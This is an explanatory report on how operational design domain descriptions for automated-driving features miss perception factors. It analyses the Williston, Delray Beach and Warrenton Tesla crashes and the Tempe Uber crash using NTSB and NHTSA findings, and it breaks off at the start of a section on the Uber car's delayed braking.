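# Automated-driving crashes caused by perception factors that operating-domain descriptions leave out

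## What an operating-domain description contains and how to test a crash against it

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated-driving feature is the set of conditions its developer built it for. A motorway feature may need painted lane lines and a central barrier, while a driverless taxi may serve only one city and not run when it snows. Drivers and regulators rely on the ODD to know where a feature should work, and test engineers derive their scenarios from it.

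Some of the best-documented automated-driving crashes happened in conditions that the operational design domain (ODD) allowed, or at least did not plainly forbid. The system failed to detect something ahead, misclassified it, or detected it but did not respond. The cause is often a perception factor, meaning a property of the object, the sensor image or the system's own processing that makes detection, classification or tracking fail. For example, an object's colour can match its background, or software can discard radar echoes from stationary objects. To judge whether anyone could have identified the danger beforehand from an entry in the ODD description, one has to know what these descriptions contain and who was responsible for watching the road.

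### The definition and the levels

The usual definition of an ODD comes from J3016, a document published by the engineering standards body SAE International. It defines an ODD as the set of operating conditions under which a given system or feature "is specifically designed to function". Examples include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the "requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024), by Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car-parts maker Bosch, quotes the definition in full and calls this a relatively high-level semantic description. Its terms are human categories such as rain, motorway and pedestrian, but a neural network receives pixels from a camera, and two scenes that fit the same description can look very different to it.

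SAE International's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, according to who does which part of the driving. The part that matters most here is object and event detection and response (OEDR), which means noticing things, recognising what they are and reacting to them.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed but does only a limited share of the OEDR. The driver does the rest and supervises the system throughout. From Level 3 up, the system does the whole driving task within its ODD, and SAE International calls it an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system may ask a person to take over, with at least several seconds' notice, while a Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. A prototype with a test operator behind the wheel still counts as an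 ADS, because the level depends on what the developer designed the system to do.

Adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, is Level 1 when it works alone. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it calculates that a collision is imminent, has no level because it acts only momentarily. SAE International reserves "driver assistance" for Level 1 and calls Level 2 "partial driving automation". In ordinary use, "driver assistance" includes Level 2 systems, and the rest of this report uses the term that way.

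### The attributes

An ODD description consists of attributes with permitted values. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, reduces it to statements with three parts: an attribute, a comparison and a value. A toy example has three of them:

- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

Each statement is true or false at a given time and place, and the vehicle is inside its ODD only while all three are true. A low sun or a worn lane line does not make any of them false.

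The attributes come mostly from two published lists. Khastgir (2020) drew up the older one, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, which the British standards body BSI issued as PAS 1883. Its international successor is ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), usually cited as ISO 34503. With BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), PAS 1883 became a guide to applying the ISO standard. Shakeri objects, with some justification, to calling these lists "ODD taxonomies". They provide a vocabulary for describing road and weather conditions in general, while an ODD is the subset of those conditions that one developer has chosen for one system.

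Both lists have the same three top-level groups. Scenery covers fixed features, such as road types, junctions, tunnels, signs, lanes, surfaces and road works. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements cover everything that moves, including the automated vehicle, whose speed is an attribute. The table lists the PAS 1883 entries most relevant to perception.

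| Condition | Entry in PAS 1883 | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rainfall intensity | Millimetres per hour, with suggested bands from light (under 2.5) to cloudburst (over 100) |
| Snow | Snowfall intensity | Visibility as a person judges it; "heavy" means under 0.5 km |
| Fog, dust, smoke | Particulates, in five kinds | Meteorological optical range, in metres |
| Ambient light | Day, night, low ambient light | Day above 2,000 lux, night below 1 lux |
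| Sun | Elevation and position | Degrees above the horizon; ahead, behind, left or right |
| Glare | A remark in the commentary on illumination | None |
| Lane markings | Listed under lanes and under road edges | None |
| Parked or stopped vehicles | Part of "traffic" | None |
| Ambulances, police cars | Presence of special vehicles | Present or absent |
| Pedestrians, cyclists, animals | Type of traffic agent | Kind only |

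The list includes some factors that affect perception. Mirage appears under road surface because light reflecting off the road can affect sensors, and dense foliage is given as an example of an "interference zone". Fog is measured by the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. Khastgir cautions that visibility figures are based on human sight and apply directly only to sensors that use visible light, so a fog limit in metres suits a camera better than a radar.

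Other entries are less detailed than they look. A description can specify lane width (one worked example in PAS 1883 requires 3.7 metres), but the document has no measure of how worn or faint the lane markings may be. It lists four kinds of road damage (cracks, potholes, ruts and swells), which do not include faded paint. Vulnerable road users include pedestrians, cyclists, horse riders, motorcyclists and people on mobility scooters, but no entry covers what they wear, how they stand or what they carry. According to the scope statement in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the 2025 guide extends the attributes for motor-vehicle type and vulnerable road users, but these finer categories still identify only the type of road user.

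ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft circulated for comment, requires whoever writes an ODD to supply an objective measure for every attribute, and the published standard has a clause on objective boundaries. Under such a rule, a developer could no longer write "visible lane markings" without saying how visibility is measured, though the developer would still choose the measure.

### What silence means

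Most perception factors go unmentioned in an ODD, so testing a crash against one often depends on how omissions are read. Under Khastgir's rule for entries within the list, a developer who picks a broad entry accepts everything beneath it, mentioned or not. A developer who writes only "day" has accepted every elevation and position of the sun, including low and directly ahead.

How to treat a factor that the description doesn't list depends on the description's style. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes a permissive ODD, which includes everything it doesn't explicitly exclude, from a restrictive one, which includes only what it names. For perception factors, the restrictive style is probably not much safer. A restrictive ODD that names "vehicles" but has no entry for colour still includes vehicles of every colour.

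ISO distinguishes the ODD, a specification of the system, from the "target operational domain", the real-world conditions where someone means to deploy it. It accepts that in practice no ODD definition will cover every real-world attribute or occurrence. Its remedy is a clearly defined boundary and a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle crosses it.

### One filled-in description

PAS 1883 includes the ODD of a real trial, which the Capri project ran off-road at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. Slightly shortened, it reads:

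- Area: shared space only; straight or curved, level or sloping
- Surface: paving or asphalt; cracks and swells allowed, potholes and ruts not; wet ground and mirage allowed, ice and flooding not
- Wind: up to 15 m/s
- Rain: up to 10 mm/h
- Snowfall: light or moderate
- Light: day, night, cloud, artificial light
- Other road users: vulnerable road users, animals, non-motorised agents

If one of these vehicles had hit someone, an investigator could have used a weather record to determine within minutes whether it was inside the wind and rain limits. The lighting line excludes nothing, and the last line includes pedestrians in any clothing at any hour, so a pedestrian in a dark coat at night is within this ODD.

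The document presents this ODD as both a checklist and text, and the two versions differ. The checklist allows snow and standing water on the ground in "small depths only", but doesn't define "small". The text version also allows them but omits the depth limit.

### Being in the domain and seeing what is there

The operational design domain (ODD) covers the conditions in which the system should work, while object and event detection and response (OEDR) is part of the driving task it performs in them. Discussions of crashes often confuse the two. A car that fails to notice a pedestrian while driving on a permitted road in permitted weather has failed at OEDR inside its ODD. ISO similarly distinguishes an ODD from a test scenario, which adds events and the behaviour of other road users. Its example is blind-spot detection, where the problem can arise on a motorway or a city-centre street, so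 naming the road type does not capture it.

In ISO's draft, an ADS must monitor current conditions, compare them with its ODD, and hand over or stop when it is about to leave. This can work for rain, which a vehicle can sense without recognising any particular object, but it works badly for a factor that hides an object, such as a pedestrian's dark coat. A system that has not detected the pedestrian has nothing to compare with its limits, so it gets no warning of a problem. Writing "no pedestrians in dark coats" into the ODD could at most help the developer decide beforehand where not to deploy the car. It would not help the car during the drive.

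A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazardous behaviour in systems that have not malfunctioned and uses the term "triggering condition" for whatever sets off that behaviour.

### Two agencies with different questions

Most of the evidence on these crashes comes from two American agencies with similar initials and quite different jobs.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that investigates accidents. It investigates only a small selection of road crashes, but does so in detail. Staff recover vehicle data, reconstruct the last seconds and interview those involved. The board then adopts a report with findings, a probable cause and safety recommendations. The NTSB cannot write vehicle rules or order a recall.

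The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, can do both. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems* lists the agency's means as education, research, safety standards and enforcement. The agency's defect investigations concern a product, and the legal question is whether a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. An inquiry usually starts as a preliminary evaluation, which NHTSA may upgrade to an engineering analysis with more data and often testing. That may end in a recall. One crash can prompt an inquiry, but a pattern across many is usually more persuasive. In a recall, the manufacturer writes the filing that describes the defect, so the filing is good evidence of what the company admits but should not be read as the agency's own finding.

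The NTSB's "probable cause" is its formal statement of why a crash happened. It is often a single long sentence, with contributing factors stated separately. It does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages.

In driver-assistance crashes this statement usually names the inattentive driver first, even where the system detected nothing at all. This is better understood as a result of how Level 2 divides responsibility than as a verdict that the technology did its job, as readers sometimes take it. The driver has the duty to watch the road, and SAE International states explicitly that a driver who neglects this duty still has it. Its definition of a "system failure" also excludes momentary lapses by Level 1 and 2 features that stem from inherent design limits. Under that definition, a Level 2 car that drives into an obstacle it was never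 designed to recognise has not had a system failure. The NTSB is not bound by SAE's definition, but it faces the same situation, in which nothing broke and the driver was responsible for noticing the obstacle.

People are bad at supervising a machine that almost always gets it right, and designers know this. The board often recognizes the problem by naming system design or company oversight as a contributing factor. Whether or not it does, readers can learn little about perception from the order in which a probable-cause statement lists the causes. The body of the report and the technical files behind it normally show what the sensors registered and when.

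### The test

Neither agency sorts crashes by whether an ODD attribute could have indicated the danger. The NTSB sometimes examines part of that question when it asks whether a feature was running outside the conditions its maker designed it for. The test below is original to this reference, and its results are not investigators' findings.

The test starts from the declared domain, meaning the limits the developer stated for the system in a manual, a safety document or the software itself. It compares the conditions at the crash with those limits first, and then with the attributes in PAS 1883 and ISO 34503, whether or not the developer used them. The test has four possible results.

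1. A declared limit was already breached. The car was on a type of road, say, that the manual ruled out.
2. A standard attribute could have excluded the crash, but only by excluding much ordinary driving as well.
3. An attribute names the condition but sets no measurable limit, so nobody can say whether the car was inside or outside.
4. No attribute fits, because the factor lies in the object's appearance or in the system's processing.

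The first answer needs care because a breach can have little to do with the failure. Suppose a manual restricts a feature to motorways and the car hits an unlit trailer on a country road. This crash would not have happened if the driver had obeyed the manual. But if the system would have missed the same trailer on a motorway, the road-type limit would have prevented the crash only by coincidence, because it did not address the system's failure to detect the trailer.

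The second answer depends on how much driving a restriction would rule out, because a narrow enough ODD can exclude any crash. Take a rule against driving with the sun lower than 20 degrees, which can be written in the terms of PAS 1883. At 40 degrees north on an equinox, the sun is that low for about an hour and three quarters after sunrise and again before sunset. That is close to 30% of daylight, much of it when people commute. Applying the rule only when the sun is straight ahead would restore some of that time, but the feature would then shut off whenever the road turned towards the sun. There is no agreed figure for how much lost driving is too much, and this answer will always involve judgement.

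The third can arise in two ways. PAS 1883 may have no measure for a condition, as with worn lane lines, or the developer may choose not to use the measure it provides. For example, a manual may say only "poor visibility" even though PAS 1883 provides a measure in metres for fog. It helps to record which applies to each crash.

The fourth holds only for the published lists, since both standards let developers add attributes, and some researchers have done so. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) extended part of ISO's list into a set of 232 concepts, of which 42 are "trigger conditions" such as a sign that has become hard to read. They left out moving objects, reasoning that existing detectors already handle them well, so even this much longer list does not cover pedestrians' clothing.

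More than one answer can apply to the same crash. If a car is going faster than its declared limit when it meets an object that its classifier has no category for, both the first and fourth answers apply.

The test has two limitations when applied to these crashes. Khastgir wrote PAS 1883 for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, noting that it may also be relevant to lower levels, and ISO 34503 is also mainly for Levels 3 and 4. Many of the crashes involve Level 2 cars, whose declared domain may be just a few paragraphs of warnings in an owner's manual. PAS 1883 also appeared only in August 2020, after several of the crashes. For those earlier crashes, the last three answers show whether today's vocabulary could have described the danger, not whether a developer at the time ignored a standard.

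## Williston 2016: the trailer, the bright sky and the road type

On May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S drove under the side of a truck's trailer without braking, and the Tesla's driver died. It was the first known death in a car running on Autopilot, Tesla's name for a group of driver-assistance features. The two federal agencies that investigated the crash both found that Tesla had not built the system to handle traffic crossing its path. Neither adopted the usual explanation, which came from Tesla, that the car's camera could not tell a white trailer from a bright sky. If that were the whole story, Williston would be a textbook case of a perception factor missing from the operational design domain (ODD).

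### Ten seconds of clear view

The driver was using adaptive cruise control (ACC) with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. That combination is Level 2 driver assistance. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from data stored in the car, the profile of the road and a witness's account (*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, 2017).

At 4:36 p.m., in clear and dry weather, the car was heading east on US-27A, a four-lane highway with a wide median, at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. An oncoming truck turned left across the car's lanes towards a side road, and the car hit the right side of the truck's trailer about 45 feet behind the truck's front. The car's headrests were at least 3.5 inches higher than the trailer's lower edge, so the trailer sheared off the roof as the car passed underneath. The car lost so little speed that its airbags deployed only when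 it hit a utility pole 8.4 seconds later.

The road crests a low hill 1,132 feet before the junction. At 74 mph a car covers that distance in 10.4 seconds, so neither driver could have had longer than that to notice the other. According to NHTSA's reconstruction, the truck was visible to the Tesla's driver for at least seven seconds. He did not brake or steer. His last action had been to raise the set speed to 74 mph, almost two minutes earlier. ACC registered no vehicle ahead in the last 95 seconds. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) and the collision warning were both switched on, but neither activated.

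Early coverage, including Fortune (2016), reported evidence that the driver may have been watching a film. The NTSB found no sign that any of his devices was in use, though damage left the results for his phone and one laptop inconclusive. It concluded that he was inattentive but could not determine why. During 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

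The board found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed to the car driver's overreliance by letting him disengage for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla advised against. These findings do not explain why the car failed to react.

### Where the bright sky came from

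Tesla published a statement titled "A Tragic Loss" on June 30, 2016, two days after NHTSA opened its investigation. Quartz's *A Tesla was involved in a fatal crash while in autopilot mode* quotes Tesla as saying that neither the car nor its driver detected "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky", and that neither braked.

Tesla's loosely worded statement put the camera and the driver in the same sentence, as if both had missed the trailer for the same reason, and did not describe how the camera's software had failed. News reports made the account more specific. According to DW's *Tesla admits first self-driving auto fatality* (2016), the camera "failed to distinguish" the trailer from the sky. The Drive's *Tesla Responds to First Known Self-Driving Car Death* gave the cause as a "lack of contrast". WRAL TechWire attributed the account to the government as well as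 to Tesla, but it appears in neither agency's final report.

Tesla also mentioned the trailer's high ride height and its position across the road. In the passage Quartz quotes, these explain why the car went under the trailer after nobody had braked. But Fortune presented them as reasons why Autopilot had not detected the trailer, and suggested that the system had a very specific weakness.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, gave some support to Fortune's reading. In a June 30 post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Tesla Autopilot death*, he wrote that the radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign" to avoid false braking. Car radars at the time measured distance and closing speed well but height poorly, so a sign gantry over a motorway appeared as a large stationary object straight ahead. A car that braked for every gantry would be dangerous. A high trailer standing or moving across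 the road can produce a similar echo because it has almost no speed along the car's direction of travel.

Within a day, Tesla and its chief executive had offered two accounts, one about the camera and one about the radar, and both could be true.

### Glare, contrast and the missing images

The NTSB provided little evidence about the light. The sun was high and behind the car. (At that place and hour, the sun is about 45 degrees above the horizon, nearly due west.) A witness who had been driving behind the truck said sun glare was not a problem.

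This is good evidence against glare, but it does not quite refute Tesla's account, although people sometimes cite it as doing so. Glare is stray light entering the lens or the eye, whereas contrast is the difference in brightness between an object and its background. With the sun behind the car, light fell directly on the side of the trailer facing the camera, and a sunlit white panel can be about as bright as the sky. The witness, approaching from the opposite direction, saw the trailer's other side against a different background.

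Only the camera's images could show whether the trailer had enough contrast against the bright sky. Investigators recovered images from the car's memory card, but they came from an unrelated event before the crash, so the NTSB made no finding on contrast. The rest of the data contained no record that the system had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The data would look the same whether the camera had missed the trailer, the radar software had discarded it, or the classifier had not recognised it as a vehicle. The NTSB also depended on Tesla to extract and interpret the data, since no commercial tool could read them.

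The car was driving down a slope of about 2%, which somewhat weakens the bright-sky explanation. If the trailer was the usual 13.5 feet high and the camera was 4.5 feet above the road, the camera was level with the top of the trailer when the car was some 420 feet away. From farther back, the whole trailer would have appeared against the ground. Its upper part could have appeared against the sky only in the last four seconds or so. This rough calculation is no substitute for an image, but it suggests that the sky was the background for only part of the approach.

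### Two sensors that had to agree

Tesla's automatic braking fused data from a forward camera and a radar. An object could trigger the braking in two ways, but the trailer was unlikely to trigger it in either.

First, the software had to recognise the trailer as a vehicle. The classifier ran on a Mobileye chip and used a large set of images of the rear ends of vehicles, because the function was meant to prevent rear-end collisions. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the report that closed the agency's investigation, concluded that the side of a trailer would not count as a "true" target in that set. If so, the classifier could have failed even with a perfectly sharp image.

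The second way applied to objects that the camera detected but the software could not classify. AEB could brake for these only if ACC was on and the radar detected them too. Requiring both sensors reduces false braking, because both have to be wrong at once, but it also causes the car to miss more objects. Suppose the camera detects a certain kind of object 90% of the time and the radar 10%, independently of each other. A car that needs both detections will brake for 9% of these objects. A car that needs only one will brake for 91%, but it will also brake for many shadows and signs.

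The radar was probably the weaker sensor here. According to NHTSA, it was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, and the truck was crossing. If Musk's description also applied, the software mistook the trailer's echo for a road sign and discarded it. In that case, a dark red trailer against a pale sky would have made no difference, because the camera alone could not trigger the brakes for an unclassified object.

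### Crossing traffic on the test track

Shortly after the crash, NHTSA tested a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track. It began with the situations AEB is meant for, in which the car ahead is stopped, moving more slowly or braking. The testers ran these with a person driving, with ACC on, and with ACC and lane centring on. Both cars avoided a collision in most of the rear-end scenarios.

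The testers then used a realistic artificial vehicle that either crossed the car's path or turned left across it. Neither car responded effectively. The agency does not report the speeds or the number of runs. The tests show that the failure did not require an unusual trailer and was not limited to Tesla, but they cannot show how a trailer's height or colour would change the result. NHTSA also asked a dozen carmakers and several suppliers about their products. None indicated that any AEB system up to the 2016 model year was designed to brake for crossing traffic.

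The industry had known about this limit for years. In an NHTSA-sponsored research project completed in 2011, engineers tried crossing-path tests but could not get reliable results from any system. They found that a system usually recognised the crossing target "very late or not at all". They also worried that making systems more sensitive to crossing vehicles would cause more false braking.

Timing was a large part of the difficulty. Nobody recovered the Williston truck's speed, but if it crossed at 11 mph, as the truck in a later and very similar crash did, its front would have entered the car's path a little under three seconds before the impact, when the Tesla was about 300 feet away. Tesla's ACC could brake at up to half the acceleration of gravity, and at that rate a car needs about 365 feet to stop from 74 mph. Even if the ACC had braked that hard as soon as the truck entered the car's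 path, the car would have reached the trailer at around 30 mph. To stop in time, a system would have had to brake harder or predict the truck's turn before the truck was in the way, as a driver watching the road routinely does.

NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2017, having identified no defect in the design or performance of AEB or Autopilot and no incident in which they had failed to perform as designed. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect existed. The NTSB found that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck", because its design did not cover crossing traffic. NHTSA's result is better read alongside that finding than as clearing the technology, which is how commentators have often treated it.

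### The road-type limit

The obvious ODD for a system that cannot detect crossing traffic is roads that vehicles enter and leave only by ramps, such as motorways. US-27A falls outside that ODD because it has junctions, driveways and access to businesses. But Tesla had described the system's limit in several ways, which makes it harder to decide whether the crash breached a declared limit.

| Where Tesla set or described the limit | Roads allowed | US-27A at the crash site |
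|---|---|---|
| Owner's manual, main Autosteer warning | "Highways and limited-access roads" | Arguably inside |
| Owner's manual, passage on restricted roads | Freeways and highways with entry and exit ramps | Outside |
| Tesla's explanation to NHTSA | Highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings | Apparently inside |
| The car's software | Any road with lane markings the system can detect | Inside |

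The NTSB took Autopilot to be intended for limited-access roads and concluded that the driver had been able to use it on roads it was not meant for. Board member Christopher Hart agreed with the report but called the manual's warning ambiguous, since US-27A is "arguably a highway". A driver who read the main warning and saw four lanes and a broad median could honestly have believed the road qualified.

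The software classified roads using map data and GPS. Earlier in the trip, the driver had used Autopilot on State Road 24, an undivided two-lane road. The software labelled that road "non-preferred" and capped his speed at 5 mph over the limit. US-27A was a "preferred" road, where he could have set the cruise control to 90 mph. Tesla had the information to keep Autopilot off both roads, but used it to regulate speed.

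On the NTSB's reading, the trip had already breached a declared limit. The breach was also relevant to the failure, which is not always the case, because the road-type limit excludes nearly all crossing traffic, which the system could not detect. Today's standard vocabulary could also express this limit. PAS 1883, the British list of ODD attributes, has entries for road types and junctions, and a description that allowed only motorways would have ruled out this trip.

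Tesla's manual did not explain why the limit to highways mattered. NHTSA compared it with a BMW manual, which warned drivers that cruise control does not slow for cross traffic. Tesla's manual listed a few situations in which the car might not detect a vehicle, then warned broadly that there were many others. A warning that the car would not brake for a truck crossing in front of it would have been harder to disregard than "Use only on highways", which sounds like advice about comfort or lane markings.

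By contrast, the bright sky would not have counted as a hazard under any of these descriptions. The crash happened in daytime, in clear, dry weather, with the sun high and behind the car. An engineer specifying the weather and lighting for a test drive would choose almost exactly these conditions as the easy case. No entry in the descriptions covers the difference in brightness between a trailer and its background.

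### If the sky mattered too

Tesla's account may still be partly right. Neither agency's evidence rules out that the camera failed to pick out the trailer. Because both sensors had to detect an unclassified object before the system would brake for it, a miss by the camera would have been enough to prevent braking. The system's failure to brake would then have had two causes, each sufficient on its own, and correcting one would have left the other in place.

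Confining Autopilot to limited-access roads such as motorways would have almost completely solved the problem if crossing traffic was the only cause. But if the camera could also fail to distinguish a white trailer from the sky, the same failure could occur on a motorway where a truck had jackknifed or overturned across the lanes. The road type, weather and light would all be within limits, and no attribute in the published lists would describe the hazard.

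There is no obvious way to write a contrast limit into an operating-domain description. Contrast depends on the colour of the object, the angle of the sun, the clouds behind the object and the camera's exposure, all of which can change within seconds. A limit also would not help a car that had not detected the object. Excluding bright skies would rule out much of the daytime driving that people buy these features for.

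The two explanations also call for different fixes. Poor contrast calls for better cameras, more varied training images or a sensor that does not depend on reflected daylight. A system with no provision for crossing traffic needs either the ability to handle it or a restriction on where the system runs. The NTSB repeated an older recommendation for radio links between vehicles, which would broadcast a truck's position, speed and heading. A car receiving that signal could respond to a trailer of any colour or height, but only if the truck had a transmitter.

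### Delray Beach and Warrenton

On March 1, 2019, another Tesla drove under a crossing trailer in Florida. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the Model 3 was travelling south on US 441 in Delray Beach at 69 mph when a truck came out of a farm's private driveway, slowed at the stop sign without fully stopping, and crossed in front of the car at about 11 mph. The driver neither braked nor steered. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint and lost its roof, and the driver died.

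The Model 3 crashed at 6:17 in the morning, nearly half an hour before sunrise, so a white trailer against a brightly lit sky cannot explain why it didn't react. Its design was newer than the Williston car's, so one crash cannot prove what happened in the other. But a nearly identical collision in near-darkness makes the bright sky look much less like a necessary part of the explanation. In both crashes, a high trailer was moving across a road with junctions and driveways, at a place where Autopilot was available.

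The board gave almost the same probable cause as in its Williston report, but it listed more contributing factors. These now included Tesla's failure to confine Autopilot to its intended conditions and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking that manufacturers imposed such limits. The corresponding statement in the Williston report had referred to Autopilot's design and the driver's use of it, but not to NHTSA.

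A third fatal crash of this kind followed on July 19, 2023, near Warrenton, Virginia. Law & Crime's *Tesla Autopilot discovered on just before deadly high-speed crash* reported that a Model Y going 70 mph hit a tractor-trailer that had pulled out of a truck stop on US 29. Newsday (2023), citing the Virginia authorities, reported that Autopilot was on and the car was speeding. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which summarises a much wider investigation of Autopilot, describes the road as a rural highway with cross traffic. The agency judged that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it, but that judgment doesn't establish which part of the car's perception failed. The road-type limit would have excluded this crash as well, since truck stops don't open directly onto limited-access roads.

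### Asking the system to enforce its own limits

After Williston, the NTSB asked the six manufacturers then selling Level 2 systems to build in safeguards that limit the systems to the conditions they were designed for, and asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that they had done so. These recommendations did not depend on knowing what the camera had registered. The NTSB reasoned that Level 2 systems have more limitations than highly automated ones and therefore need their ODDs enforced at least as strictly. Hart observed that very few owners read the manual, so a warning there does little for most drivers.

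Tesla had by then released a September 2016 software update that shortened the time a driver could go without touching the wheel, made some warnings depend on the type of road, and locked out Autosteer after three warnings. Drivers could still switch Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were adequate.

The recommendation's two most important recipients both responded unfavorably. NTSB (2021) recounts their replies in comments on a proposed federal safety framework. Tesla said that ODD limits "are not applicable" to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where the system may be used. This argument has some logic, since the driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for supervising it everywhere. But SAE International's definition of an ODD covers Level 2 features, and Tesla was in effect treating the limits it had written into its own manual as advice.

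NHTSA replied that it had "no current plans" to develop a verification method. It would instead use its enforcement powers if it found incidents in which a system did not perform as designed. That criterion could not have applied to Williston, because NHTSA had already concluded that the system there performed as designed. It would not apply to a repeat of the crash either, as long as the design left crossing traffic to the driver. The NTSB objected more broadly, calling the approach misguided because it meant waiting for problems to occur.

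As of February 2021, the board rated NHTSA's and Tesla's responses unacceptable and the other manufacturers' responses acceptable. By then it had investigated another fatal Autopilot crash, in Mountain View, California, and had asked NHTSA to evaluate whether the ability to use Autopilot outside its intended ODD posed an unreasonable safety risk. It had also asked for consumer crash-avoidance tests to include the profiles of vehicles crossing the road. NHTSA had published draft test procedures for cross traffic in late 2019 but described the work as for research only.

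Tesla continued to use road type to restrict speed. In *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2023), it defended itself over a different crash, in which a driver ran a stop sign. Tesla wrote that Autopilot had restricted the car to 45 mph because of the type of road, and that the driver had overridden this by pressing the accelerator to hold 60 mph. The car displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake. The software treated the road as one that called for caution but still allowed Autopilot to be used on it.

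*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the NTSB's report on two collisions involving Ford cars, again found an overall lack of federal guidelines for partial automation as of March 2026. The board asked the Department of Transportation to issue comprehensive guidelines addressing known system limitations and listed four subjects: integration with other safety functions, driver engagement, complacency and misuse, and maximum speeds. A restriction by road type could fall under misuse, but the board did not list it separately.

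## Tempe 2018: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car kept a much fuller log than the Tesla in Williston, whose recorded data could not show whether its sensors had picked up the trailer. The Uber car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, some 350 feet away. The software tracked her from then on, and the car had room to stop. Conditions that night were within every limit Uber had set for the system. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

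### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), radars, cameras and its own automated driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was heading north in the right-hand lane of N. Mill Avenue. Herzberg walked out from the median on the car's left, where there was no crosswalk, towards the right-hand kerb.

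The table follows the log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software used the label "other" for objects it could not identify.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary | None |
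| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Along the left lane or stationary | Plan to slow for a right turn ahead |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it on the right |
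| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Emergency recognised; braking withheld for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Alert to operator; plan for a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel, disengaging the system |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed before impact for a planned right turn at the next junction, not in reaction to Herzberg. Until the emergency, only one of its plans took any account of her. That plan, made 1.5 seconds before impact, was to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards, and 0.3 seconds later it was no longer possible.

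### How the labels produced wrong predictions

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (earlier positions, which give speed and direction) and a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane.

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. A single position gives no direction of travel, so at 4.2 seconds before impact, and again at 2.6 seconds, the software predicted that a woman walking across the road would stay where she was. Her label changed five times between the first detection and the emergency, not counting a period in the middle when it alternated rapidly.

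The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. This is reasonable for a traffic cone, but an unidentified object 10 feet out from the kerb may well be crossing the road.

The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that one would cross mid-block, but only from measured velocity and only while it kept detecting the person and labelling them a pedestrian. It never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, so it never made this prediction for her.

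The system could probably classify people as pedestrians even when they were not near a crosswalk. The analysis in the NTSB's report states that the system could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to jaywalk, and the report's fuller description of the design says that only the goal it assigned to a pedestrian depended on a crosswalk. However, another passage in the report attributes the missing pedestrian label to the lack of a crosswalk, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near one.

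Lost tracking history is the best-known of these faults, but judging by the log, keeping the history would probably not have been enough. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the label stayed at "bicycle" and the software had a tracking history. A person at normal walking pace moves well over a metre in that time, yet the software still predicted that the "bicycle" would travel along the left lane, presumably because it gave the goal more weight than the sideways movement. This is an inference, since the NTSB cautions that path prediction drew on more factors than its table lists.

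### The second without braking

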